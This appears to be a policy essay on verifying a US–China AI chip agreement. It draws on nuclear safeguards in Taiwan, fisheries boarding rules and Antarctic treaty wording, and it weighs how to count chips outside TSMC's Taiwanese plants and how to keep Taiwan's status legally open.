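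In 1998, 14 years after Beijing joined the IAEA, Taipei's nuclear regulator exchanged letters with the agency and accepted the measures in the Model Additional Protocol. These measures give inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for nuclear work that a government has not declared. Taipei needed neither a seat in the agency nor a new treaty to take on this obligation. It has also posted a nuclear expert to its Vienna office since 1995 to work with the agency.

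The IAEA calls the island "Taiwan, China". Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds Taiwan in a footnote. The next footnote says that the names in the report imply no opinion about the legal status of any territory. Taipei generally objects to the name "Taiwan, China" elsewhere, but it has not stopped the agency's inspections because of it.

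### The weapons programme

Taiwan nevertheless tried to develop nuclear weapons while it was under safeguards. The programme began in 1964, after China's first nuclear test. A military research institute planned to acquire a heavy-water reactor and a plant to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. The Canadian reactor, which started up in 1973, was a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taipei was running its small nuclear programme with a weapons option in mind.

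Washington intervened repeatedly in the late 1970s. In 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel, and American pressure led Taipei to dismantle its reprocessing facilities. Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States. The CIA had recruited him years earlier, and his information led the Reagan administration to insist that Taipei end the programme. Taiwan shut the reactor down that year.

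IAEA inspectors reportedly found weaknesses in how Taiwan tracked the reactor's spent fuel in the 1970s. But their main task was to account for listed material, and scientists can design a weapon or build an empty laboratory without diverting any of it. A spy provided the decisive evidence in 1988, and the pressure came from the United States, which supplied Taiwan's weapons and had a say over its reactor fuel.

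A chip inspectorate could have the same blind spot, since inspectors who checked every die at TSMC's declared packaging plants might learn nothing about an undeclared plant elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need the right from the start to visit other packaging companies in Taiwan and to check who had bought packaging equipment, whereas the IAEA and Taiwan began with a narrow agreement and widened it decades later. Washington and Beijing would also continue to use their own intelligence agencies, as expected by Scher and colleagues, whose draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance.

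Taiwan's record since then has been very good. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA inspects only specified items and concludes only that those items remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Taiwan's two agreements are also limited to specified items, but the agency gives it a stronger finding, that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. The main reason is probably that the measures Taiwan accepted in 1998 let inspectors look for undeclared material too. Taiwan has received the stronger finding for 19 years in a row, the Nuclear Safety Commission reports. Only 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol received it for 2025, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026).

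The inspections behind this finding take little time. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* lists 108 person-days of work between July 2024 and June 2025, about half a working year for one inspector. About a third of that work concerned moving spent fuel into dry storage at Taiwan's oldest nuclear plant. The list also appears to include six unannounced inspections. On 2 May 2025, inspectors checked the design of the old Canadian reactor, 37 years after it shut down.

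### How far the comparison holds for chips

Both nuclear agreements date from a time when Washington still recognised Taipei, and the IAEA would be very unlikely to sign a new one with "the Government of the Republic of China" today. The 1998 letters and the 2014 agreement show that later additions are possible, but each built on an existing arrangement, which a chip inspectorate would not have. Beijing had only to tolerate inspections that were already under way when it joined the IAEA, whereas a compute agreement would require it to help set them up, which is a much more deliberate act and harder to explain at home. Beijing has also been less accommodating elsewhere. Taiwan remains excluded from the chemical weapons regime, for example.

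The IAEA was also an established organisation by 1971. It had an inspection manual, rules on inspectors' immunity and seven years' experience in Taiwan. A new inspectorate would have to write its own rules while the US and China argued over each of them. The White House dislikes global governance, so it might prefer a small technical office to anything like a second IAEA.

Beijing would also have a stronger reason to want chip inspections than it had to want nuclear ones. Chinese leaders feared a Taiwanese bomb and had long named it as a possible reason to use force. Safeguards helped to prevent one, and Beijing could benefit from them without relying on any particular figure in the agency's accounts. With chips, it would want the figures themselves, to learn how many AI chips TSMC was making for American companies. It would therefore also have a stronger reason to argue about who carried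 out the inspections.

Taiwan still depends on the United States, but in a different way. In the mid-1980s nuclear power supplied about half of Taiwan's electricity, from American-designed reactors that needed American cooperation for fuel. Washington could have threatened that supply with little harm to itself. Taiwan's last reactor closed in May 2025, though the government has since taken steps towards restarting two plants, Focus Taiwan reports. TSMC depends on American software, machines and customers, but withholding the machines would also cut off Nvidia's chips, so the threat would be less believable.

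Taipei has reasons of its own to cooperate. Kassenova attributes Taiwan's nonproliferation policy partly to American pressure and partly to a wish to be as involved in the international community as its status allows. Taiwan has copied the control lists of four export-control groups that will not admit it. A chip inspectorate would give Taipei a formal relationship with an international body, which few organisations can offer it, in a field where its cooperation is indispensable.

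Taiwan's enforcement has been weaker than its rules, however. Kassenova describes a Taiwanese company that made 14 shipments of computers for North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes in 2006 and 2007. The people responsible received minimum sentences, which the court suspended. An inspectorate would also depend on Taiwanese prosecutors, so it should ask for a law with serious penalties before it starts work.

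The largest difference is what inspectors have to count. Spent reactor fuel comes in large, radioactive assemblies that rarely move. Inspectors can seal a container, leave a camera running and return months later. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA description of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals worldwide. A packaging plant ships large numbers of small, nearly identical products every week, and inspectors could not seal the production line without stopping it.

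Cameras and electronic records would reduce the need for inspectors but not remove it. Stationing two inspectors every day at each of just four of TSMC's Taiwanese packaging plants would take 2,920 person-days a year, about 27 times the nuclear effort. The cost would be trivial compared with the value of the chips, but a permanent presence would expose inspectors to far more of TSMC's secrets than a few short visits. An ordinary power station also has less to hide from competitors than a chipmaker does, so the nuclear record provides little evidence of how well an inspectorate would protect yield figures.

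The nuclear case shows that an international body can inspect sites in Taiwan for decades without anyone settling the island's status. It is much weaker evidence that Washington and Beijing could set up such a body now.

### Who could do the inspecting

Hiring some former IAEA staff to write the new body's procedures would be more realistic than asking the IAEA to inspect TSMC. The IAEA already has access to Taiwan, a name for the island that Beijing tolerates, and long experience with reluctant governments. But its statute concerns nuclear energy, and an amendment would need acceptance by two-thirds of its members, many of which have no stake in AI chips. Its inspectors are also trained to measure uranium and plutonium.

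Washington and Beijing could instead each nominate neutral countries to provide inspectors, much as the two sides in the Korean War did. The 1953 armistice, which American and Chinese commanders both signed, set up a commission to check that neither side brought in additional weapons. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The teams often could not agree on what they had found, and each side accused the other of obstructing them. In 1956 the American-led UN Command ended their inspections in the South. A chip inspectorate whose members represented two camps would probably fail in the same way, since each camp could interpret disputed yield figures in its own favor.

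Recruiting inspectors individually would work better than recruiting national delegations. Under the IAEA's rules, a government can object to a particular inspector, and the agency then proposes someone else. If Washington, Beijing and Taipei all had this right, Taipei could decline Chinese citizens without the agreement having to exclude them explicitly, and Beijing could decline Americans in return. Refusals would need to be limited, because otherwise any of the three could block inspections by rejecting everyone.

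Few suitable people would be left, because engineers who understand advanced packaging mostly work for TSMC, its competitors or its suppliers. A former Samsung or Intel engineer would have a conflict of interest. Retired TSMC engineers would know where to look, but Beijing might suspect them of loyalty to the company or to Taipei. The inspectorate could hire them as trainers. It could also bar its inspectors from working for a chipmaker for several years after they leave.

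Singapore and Malaysia look like good places to recruit inspectors because both have large chip-packaging industries and close economic ties with the United States and China. Singapore would also be a sensible headquarters, since it is one of the few places that Beijing and Taipei have both accepted for sensitive business. It hosted the first high-level talks between the two sides of the strait in 1993 and the 2015 meeting between Xi and Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president.

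A private inspection company would be quicker to set up than a new international body. Such companies routinely check cargo for buyers and governments that do not trust a seller's paperwork. Under the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq, Lloyd's Register and then the Geneva company Cotecna checked humanitarian goods as they entered the country. Cotecna's role became a scandal when it emerged that the company had employed the UN secretary-general's son. Inspectors at TSMC would face greater temptations, since a single yield report could be worth a great deal to a competitor or an investor.

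Commercial inspectors would have a large diplomatic advantage, because a contract with an inspection company would imply nothing about Taiwan's status. TSMC already admits outside auditors. Washington and Beijing could choose the company jointly, share the cost and receive its reports at the same time. Taipei would still have to authorise access and the release of protected information, probably through an AIT–TECRO agreement. Beijing could more easily accept a commercial audit of TSMC, with which it already does business, than a new international organisation with an office in Taipei.

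## The case for counting chips without entering Taiwan's fabs

Every arrangement described so far would put someone inside TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which requires Taipei's permission and wording that Beijing can accept. Washington and Beijing could avoid both requirements by counting chips everywhere except in those plants.

The case for counting chips without entering Taiwan's fabs is strong because an AI chip leaves records in several countries. An American company usually designs and sells it, and South Korean or American companies supply its memory. The machines that print its finest circuits come from the Netherlands, and the finished chip ends up in a data centre. An agreement could give inspectors access to these records and sites, and to China's own fabs, without specifying who has the authority to admit them to fabs in Taiwan.

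Inspectors can also check the records against one another. Nvidia's top Blackwell chips each contain eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. Anyone hiding 100,000 of these chips would have to explain 800,000 missing stacks and several billion dollars of missing revenue, and would need a building with about 200 megawatts of power to run the chips.

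| Evidence | What it counts | Who must consent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' sales records | AI chips sold, by model and buyer | Washington and the companies | Unsold stock, smuggling, chips designed by Chinese companies |
| Memory makers' records | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | Seoul, Washington and three companies | Stacks in storage, AI chips that use other memory |
| Lithography machines | Capacity to make advanced chips | The Hague and ASML | What the machines are used for |
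| TSMC's plants abroad | Wafers and dies made there | The host government and TSMC | Dies made in Taiwan, and nearly all packaging |
| Data centres | Chips installed | The host government and the owner | Small or hidden sites, chips in storage |

### Sales and memory records

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue between chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price, so an error in the price causes an error in the count. For example, US$60 billion in revenue from one model would mean 2 million chips at US$30,000 each but only 1.5 million at US$40,000.

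Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to count because Amazon installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites in January 2026 and takes these to be perhaps half of all those deployed, which gives a total of 2.6 million. The total would be 3.25 million if the two sites held 40 per cent of the chips, or about 2.2 million if they held 60 per cent.

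Auditing the companies' own books would remove most of these errors. Washington could require American designers to accept such audits without asking Taipei or TSMC, and the audits would also fill the gap that BIS's foundry reports leave for approved designers. Congress already takes an interest in the subject, and senators were due to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December about the company's sales abroad, according to the Associated Press's *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

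Even accurate sales records don't show where a chip is today. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips may not start running until weeks or months later. American sales records also would not have included the dies TSMC made for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei, because no American company designed or sold them.

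Memory records might have revealed those dies, since Huawei's processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. An auditor would need to check only the three memory makers' records. Most of the memory stacks have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and South Korean customs records could confirm many of those shipments.

Converting a count of stacks into a count of chips requires knowing which chips the stacks went into. Sixteen million stacks are enough for 2 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which use eight each, or about 2.7 million Nvidia H200s, which use six. Some AI processors, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, use ordinary graphics memory and would not appear in the count. Micron, one of the three makers of the stacks, has large memory plants in Taiwan, so physically checking all of its production would again raise the problem of access to sites there.

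A secret order by the US government would be the hardest for Beijing to detect. Nvidia could design the chips and Micron could supply the memory, and both are American. TSMC would hold the only other complete record of the order. An agreement that left TSMC out would therefore give up the production records that Washington controls least.

### Lithography machines and data centres

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its delivery and service records would show where the machines are, which would make it very hard to equip a secret leading-edge fab. The records would show much less about how many AI chips are made. AI chips use only a small share of advanced logic dies, so TSMC could make twice as many by printing fewer phone processors, without buying new machines. Packaging would limit such an increase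 long before lithography did. EUV records also can't be used to set an upper limit on estimates of Chinese production, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors with an older type of machine.

The parties could count chips most directly at data centres. Washington and Beijing can each admit inspectors to sites on their own territory, and would need other governments' consent only for sites elsewhere. The main difficulty is finding the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities with about 3 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent of the world's total. That project looked only for large facilities, and inspectors with access to electricity records could find many more.

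Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could realistically visit them all. But the same estimate puts the number that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about a hundred H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go undiscovered, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

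TSMC already checks the location, construction and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips do not sit in inventory, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei also said customers overstate what they need, even when each is trying to tell the truth. An auditor should therefore count deliveries rather than orders.

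### What TSMC makes in Arizona

Arizona is the obvious place to inspect TSMC outside Taiwan, because Washington can admit inspectors there, including Chinese ones, on its own authority. The site is growing quickly. The second fab was due to receive its equipment in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the third should follow in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that on 4 December, as Trump visited, TSMC announced another US$100 billion for the campus, which could bring the total to US$365 billion. The company is also considering a plant in Texas, according to *Trump set to launch major TSMC expansion* (The News International, 2026).

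The Arizona campus's current output is less clear. TSMC describes the campus as producing "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, which may refer to the finished site rather than current production. For comparison, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) gives TSMC's company-wide targets as 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and 125,000 a month for CoWoS packaging.

Much of what TSMC makes in Arizona is not for AI. The Associated Press reports that its customers there include Apple and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The chips counted in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) are Apple's. If those are phone processors and a wafer holds about 500 good ones, Apple alone would need roughly 17,000 wafers a month, which could easily be most of the first fab's output.

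AI chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. In late July 2026, TSMC had just produced some of the first GB300 processors made in the US, and they had to be flown to Taiwan to be finished, according to Saleem (2026), *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's current AI chips. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews also reported that the processors had to go to Taiwan. So did dies from the first US-made Blackwell wafer in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.*

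This will probably not change before 2027 or 2028. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) expected TSMC's two packaging plants in Arizona to open by 2028. It also reported that the first would focus on SoIC, a different way of stacking dies, so CoWoS work would still rely on Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that I-Connect007 expected to start operating in 2027 or 2028. TSMC and Amkor have since signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026).

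Until those plants open, inspectors in Arizona could count AI dies leaving for Taiwan but could not trace them to finished chips, many of which would never return to Arizona. The visits would still be useful because Arizona uses the same 4-nanometre technology as some of the Taiwanese fabs, so its yields would help inspectors judge roughly whether the figures TSMC declared for Taiwan were plausible. TSMC might reasonably object that disclosing those yields would expose secrets that Taiwanese law protects.

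Moving production abroad would not remove Taipei's influence either. TSMC needed approval from Taiwan's investment regulator to put another US$20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary (Han 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Taipei could delay the next approval if it thought Washington was using Arizona to bypass it. TSMC also told investors that it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, so Taiwan's share of production may fall only slowly, even with so much investment in the United States.

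### How good the outside estimates are

Epoch AI's count is still the best public guide to who owns frontier AI chips, though it leaves 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips without a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 1.1 million of those belong to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Epoch AI estimates that the 4.5 million chips were sold but does not know which company has each one, so it would be wrong to call them all missing. The total of 20.2 million is also an estimate and could be wrong even if every known sale had a named buyer. Epoch AI publishes a range for its ownership estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its models, and leaves out smuggled chips and unsold inventory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September, estimates how much computing power five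 leading developers use. Most AI developers rent their chips, so these estimates do not show who owns them or reduce the number without a known owner.

Estimates of Chinese production are worse. Figures for Huawei's 2025 output from Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, differ by about 50 per cent. Huawei does not publish sales by chip model, as an American company might, and analysts have to guess how many of SMIC's dies work. Inspecting TSMC would do little to improve these estimates, because Washington would need access to SMIC and to Huawei's books.

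Rapid growth adds another source of error. TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. At that rate, a capacity figure that was correct six months ago would now be about 25 per cent too low.

Some supporters of a deal think intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5 per cent, especially if both governments tried to help. That seems possible for American chips if the companies disclose their records, but optimistic for Chinese ones, given how widely public estimates vary. Comparing several estimates would help less than one might hope, because many rely on the same analysts and company statements and may share the same mistakes.

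### What the errors mean for an agreement

Suppose that the world has N chips, that a share t of them came from Taiwan, and that outsiders know the Taiwanese number only to within an error e. If they know the rest exactly, then:

uncertainty in the total = N × t × e

If 90 per cent of a stock of 10 million chips comes from Taiwan, and the count of those Taiwanese chips has an error of 10 per cent, the total is uncertain by 900,000 chips in either direction. For a stock of 20.2 million, the uncertainty is about 1.8 million. The 10 per cent error is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one for estimates based on public information.

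Better records would reduce the uncertainty much more than moving factories would. If Taiwan's share fell from 90 to 70 per cent, the uncertainty would fall from 900,000 chips to 700,000. If audits of sales and memory records cut the error from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the uncertainty would fall to 180,000 chips, even if TSMC moved no factories. This is the best argument for starting with American designers and memory makers.

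Whether a counting error matters depends on the agreement. Suppose one side has 10 million chips and the other fails to find 5 per cent of them. If the two agree to destroy a fixed share of the counted chips, all 500,000 uncounted chips survive.

| Agreed cut | Chips meant to remain | Chips that actually remain | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000,000 | 8,100,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 5,250,000 | 5% |
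| 90% | 1,000,000 | 1,450,000 | 45% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 595,000 | 495% |

After a 90 per cent cut, the side with hidden chips would have nearly 50 per cent more than it was allowed. To keep that excess below 10 per cent, inspectors would have to find about 99 per cent of the original stock. No outside estimate comes close to that. Inspectors who entered TSMC's fabs would not find chips that left years ago, but the company's old production records would show how many to look for. TSMC could hand over copies of those records without letting inspectors in, though Taipei would have to authorise the release.

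An agreement that only required the two sides to exchange figures would tolerate much larger errors, because they could publish a range and narrow it over time. A loose cap would also tolerate them. If each side could add 5 million chips a year and estimates were accurate to within 9 per cent, for instance, they could agree to count only estimates above 5.5 million as violations. A government could exceed the cap by a few hundred thousand chips without being caught, but that would matter little beside the millions it was allowed.

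Limits on training runs fall in between. If a count missed 900,000 H100-class chips, those chips could carry out about three 100-day runs of 10²⁷ operations at once, and 10²⁷ is the looser of the proposed limits. But each run would need about 290,000 chips working together and roughly 290 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide from satellites. Outside evidence might therefore be enough to verify that limit, but not the one in the MIRI draft, which about 290 chips could break.

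A halt to AI chip production would be the hardest to check from outside. TSMC's fabs would keep making phone processors, so neither their electricity use nor their lithography machines would show whether they had stopped making AI dies. A fall in memory shipments would be good evidence of a halt, but a packaging plant with stored memory could keep working for months. The first sign of a violation might be new chips in a data centre, long after TSMC had made them. To verify a halt, Washington and Beijing would need someone inside Taiwan's packaging plants, which would require Taipei's consent after all.

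## Can wording keep Taiwan's status open?

If inspectors entered TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan, Beijing and Taipei would each want to know whether the visits could later count as evidence against its position on Taiwan's status. The visits might strengthen Beijing's claim to the island, Taiwan's separate standing, or neither.

### How an inspection could become evidence

International lawyers infer a government's position on territory from its conduct as well as its declarations. Recognition is the simplest example. A government can recognise a state explicitly, or by doing something that only makes sense between states, such as sending an ambassador. Lawyers are slow to infer recognition from anything less, because governments often have to deal with authorities they do not recognise. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow,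 so East Germany could sign in Moscow without the United States having to accept its signature.

A government can also weaken its legal position by staying silent, which lawyers call acquiescence. In 1908 Thailand received French maps that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, and it did not object. In 1930 a Thai prince visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Thailand again did not protest. The International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia in 1962, largely because of this silence.

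Repeated practice counts too. In 2008 the same court awarded Singapore a small island, Pedra Branca, that Malaysia also claimed. Part of Singapore's evidence was that it had decided whether Malaysian officials could visit. The question of who admits inspectors to a fab in Hsinchu is similar. If inspectors entered on Beijing's authority and Taipei let them in, Beijing could cite this as an example of its control over visits to Taiwan. Permits issued by Taipei would support Taipei's position, but only slightly, because it has issued entry permits for decades.

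A court would probably give the inspections little weight either way. Judges usually discount acts after a dispute has begun, unless they continue an earlier practice, and this dispute is more than 75 years old. No court is likely to hear the case, since only states can appear before the International Court of Justice and both sides must consent. The evidence matters more to other governments, to UN officials choosing a name for Taiwan, and to anyone deciding whether to help the island in a crisis. These audiences do not apply rules of evidence, so a phrase that appears in enough documents can influence them even if it has no legal force.

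### The Antarctic model

A without-prejudice clause in a treaty provides that nothing done under the treaty affects anyone's claim to territory or status. The best-known example is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims.

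Under the first paragraph of Article IV, a party that joins the treaty does not give up a claim or the basis for one, or change its position on whether it recognises anyone else's claim. Under the second, no activity while the treaty is in force "shall constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Article VII of the treaty also lets observers from the main parties inspect every station at any time, with complete freedom of access, and Article VIII keeps them subject only to their own country's jurisdiction. China's Zhongshan station stands on land that Australia claims. An American observer can inspect it without Australia's permission, and neither the visit nor Australia's silence about it affects the Australian claim. China joined the treaty in 1983, so it already accepts this arrangement in Antarctica.

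Antarctica was an easier case, however. All seven claimants signed the treaty, and Article IV protects only the parties' positions. Taipei would not be a party to a US–China agreement, so copying the Antarctic wording would leave it unprotected. Beijing would also refuse to freeze its claim as Article IV's second paragraph does, because Chinese law obliges its officials to keep pressing for unification. And no separate government controls the land in Antarctica, whereas inspectors at TSMC would depend on Taipei's permits every week.

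A compute agreement would need a broader clause in one respect and a narrower one in another. It might read:

> Nothing in this agreement, and nothing that anyone does to carry it out, supports or weakens any position on the status of any territory or of the authorities there, whether or not they are party to it.

This wording covers Taipei without naming it, as well as permits, inspection reports and the names inspectors use. It leaves all three governments free to keep their stated positions. The agreement between AIT and TECRO would need the same sentence, because most of the politically awkward acts would take place under that agreement.

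Beijing could still object that a clause about "positions" implies a genuine dispute over Taiwan, which it denies. Referring to "any territory" would weaken that objection, since the clause could equally apply to a data centre on a contested border. Beijing accepted similar language in its 1997 fisheries agreement with Japan, which provides that nothing in it prejudices either side's position on the law of the sea, although the two countries dispute the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu. Taipei also claims the islands, and its 2013 fisheries arrangement with Japan, signed by two unofficial bodies, contains a similar sentence.

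A clause stating that inspections prove nothing about Taiwan's status cannot prevent a spokesperson from citing an inspection as proof. But it lets others reply that the spokesperson's own government agreed to the clause. This works only if the rest of the text is consistent with the clause. An annex that listed TSMC's plants under "China" could lead readers to believe the annex and ignore the clause.

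### Names that let Taiwan join

Three international bodies have admitted both Beijing and Taipei by describing Taiwan as something other than a state.

Article XII of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) founding agreement lets a "separate customs territory" join if it has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". Taipei sets its own tariffs, so it qualifies whatever its political status. China joined in December 2001, and the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu joined three weeks later. This order followed a 1992 agreement among members of the WTO's predecessor to deal with Beijing's application first.

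After Taiwan joined the WTO, its entry into a separate WTO agreement on government procurement took years, partly because its list of purchasing bodies included titles that sounded like those of a national government. The members settled the matter with a statement that the terminology had no implications for sovereignty, and Taiwan joined the agreement in 2009. The statement was in effect a without-prejudice clause, and it covered a document much like the list of plants that an inspection agreement would need.

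Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) calls its members "economies". In 1991 South Korea, which held the chair, negotiated a memorandum that admitted China, Hong Kong and "Chinese Taipei" together. Taipei had already accepted that name for the Olympics. The English word "Chinese" can refer to a culture or to a country, and the two sides have translated it differently. Taipei writes *Zhonghua Taibei*, which suggests the culture, while Beijing has sometimes written *Zhongguo Taibei*, which suggests the country.

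Taiwan accepted restrictions on who could represent it in order to join APEC. The memorandum distinguishes sovereign states from regional economies, and Taiwan's foreign minister does not attend the ministerial meetings. Its president has never gone to the annual leaders' meeting and sends an envoy instead. In 2001, when Shanghai hosted, Beijing rejected Taipei's choice of envoy, and Taiwan stayed away from the leaders' meeting but remained a member of APEC.

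The third description, "fishing entity", comes from a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks. Taiwan's Ministry of Agriculture says other governments created the term to bring Taiwan under international rules, because Taiwan has a distant-water fleet of about 1,000 vessels. A catch limit that left out such a fleet would have protected few fish. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to TSMC because of its position in AI chips.

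### Boarding and inspection in the Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) is the closest precedent for physical inspection, because China and Taiwan both belong to it and its members board and inspect one another's vessels. The most detailed account is Liao's (2020) National Taiwan University master's thesis, *The Law and Practice of Fishing Entities on High Seas Boarding*.

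Negotiators finished the commission's founding convention in 2000. Under Article 9 and Annex I, a fishing entity that agrees to be bound by the convention's rules may take part in the commission's work, including its decisions. Taiwan signed a separate document instead of the convention and became a member in November 2004 as Chinese Taipei. It is not a contracting party, so it has no vote on inviting new members to the convention. Liao reports that the result satisfied neither Beijing nor Taipei.

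Boarding was harder to agree on than catch limits. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so boarding another country's vessel looks like an act of state. When the commission drew up its boarding procedures, China strongly opposed giving Taiwan a role, arguing that boarding is a symbol of sovereignty.

The compromise made inspections involving Taiwan optional for each country. WCPFC's *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) reproduces the 2006 rules. Paragraph 5 lets contracting parties board one another's fishing vessels. Paragraph 6 applies the same procedures between a contracting party and a fishing entity, such as Taiwan, only if the contracting party has notified the commission that it agrees. Taiwan therefore has a separate inspection arrangement with each country that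 has sent a notice.

According to WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection* page, last updated in June 2025, seven countries have done so: New Zealand, the Cook Islands, the United States, Japan, France, Australia and Canada. China is not on the list. Both China and Taiwan have registered inspection ships, and the Inquirer reports that China registered 26 coast guard vessels in 2024. But without a notice from Beijing, the procedures do not apply between the two, so neither may board the other's fishing vessels under the commission's rules.

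The commission replaced the 2006 rules in December 2025. In a proposal for the revision, Korea asked only for new wording on which vessels to inspect first, so the provision on fishing entities has probably survived.

A 2009 incident showed that the notices matter. A French warship tried to board a Taiwanese vessel, although France had not sent a notice. Taiwanese officials objected, and France admitted the mistake and sent its notice that December.

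Since then the system has worked well. Liao counts 246 boardings of Taiwanese vessels by other members between 2010 and July 2019, including 100 by American inspectors and 86 by French inspectors. Taiwan boarded three foreign vessels, two American and one Japanese. Its government treats being boarded as routine. After New Zealand's navy inspected the *Yi Rong No. 6*, Taiwan's Fisheries Agency called it "a normal practice" for the inspecting member to report its findings, according to FiskerForum's *Taiwanese fishing vessels accept NZ's high seas boarding and inspection*.

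China doesn't need to board Taiwanese vessels because other members do. Inspectors send their reports to both the commission and the authorities responsible for the vessel, and the commission publishes summary figures. Beijing therefore gets some assurance, without dealing with Taipei, that Taiwanese vessels are following the rules.

Beijing also has a reason never to send a notice. By sending one, it would concede that Taiwanese vessels sail under an authority separate from its own. Beijing considers these vessels Chinese, and a government does not need an international procedure to inspect its own ships.

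Several details of the procedures would be worth copying:

- Inspectors fly the commission's flag and carry an identity card approved under its rules, and they tell the ship's master that they are acting on its authority. The inspectors' own government stays in the background.
- The rules refer to the "authorities" of a vessel, a word that fits Taipei without implying that it is a state.
- Each side keeps its own terms at home. The commission's documents use "Chinese Taipei", while Taiwan's Coast Guard Administration's *Regulations for Coast Guard Administration to Conduct WCPFC High Seas Boarding* (2018) limit boarding to vessels of countries that have agreed to apply the procedures with the "Republic of China".

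The commission also shows how much recognition other governments can express without causing a crisis. In their notices, France, Australia and New Zealand wrote that they "recognize" that the procedures apply between them and the fishing entity. The United States, Japan and the Cook Islands avoided the word. Liao argues that every notice is an act of recognition whatever verb it uses, because a government that accepts an exception to Taiwan's control over its ships must first accept that Taiwan has that control.

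The argument is persuasive for ships but does not extend to statehood, and Liao accepts that the legal effect stays within each fisheries body. Even Russia, which supports Beijing's claim to Taiwan, used "recognize" in a notice it sent to the North Pacific Fisheries Commission in 2019, evidently without thinking that this changed its policy on Taiwan. An inspection agreement could include similar language if it recognised control over a specific thing, such as access to a building.

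Newer fisheries bodies have copied the arrangement, but on slightly worse terms for Taiwan. The 2003 convention on tuna in the eastern Pacific sets out Taiwan's rights in its main text, while the South Pacific convention of 2009 puts them in its last annex. The North Pacific convention of 2012 omits fishing entities from a clause on the "right and duty" to take certain measures in port. Liao attributes the omission to Beijing's growing determination to keep words that suggest sovereignty from being applied to Taiwan. Negotiators for a body that started work in 2027 would probably face harder bargaining over such words than their counterparts did in 2000.

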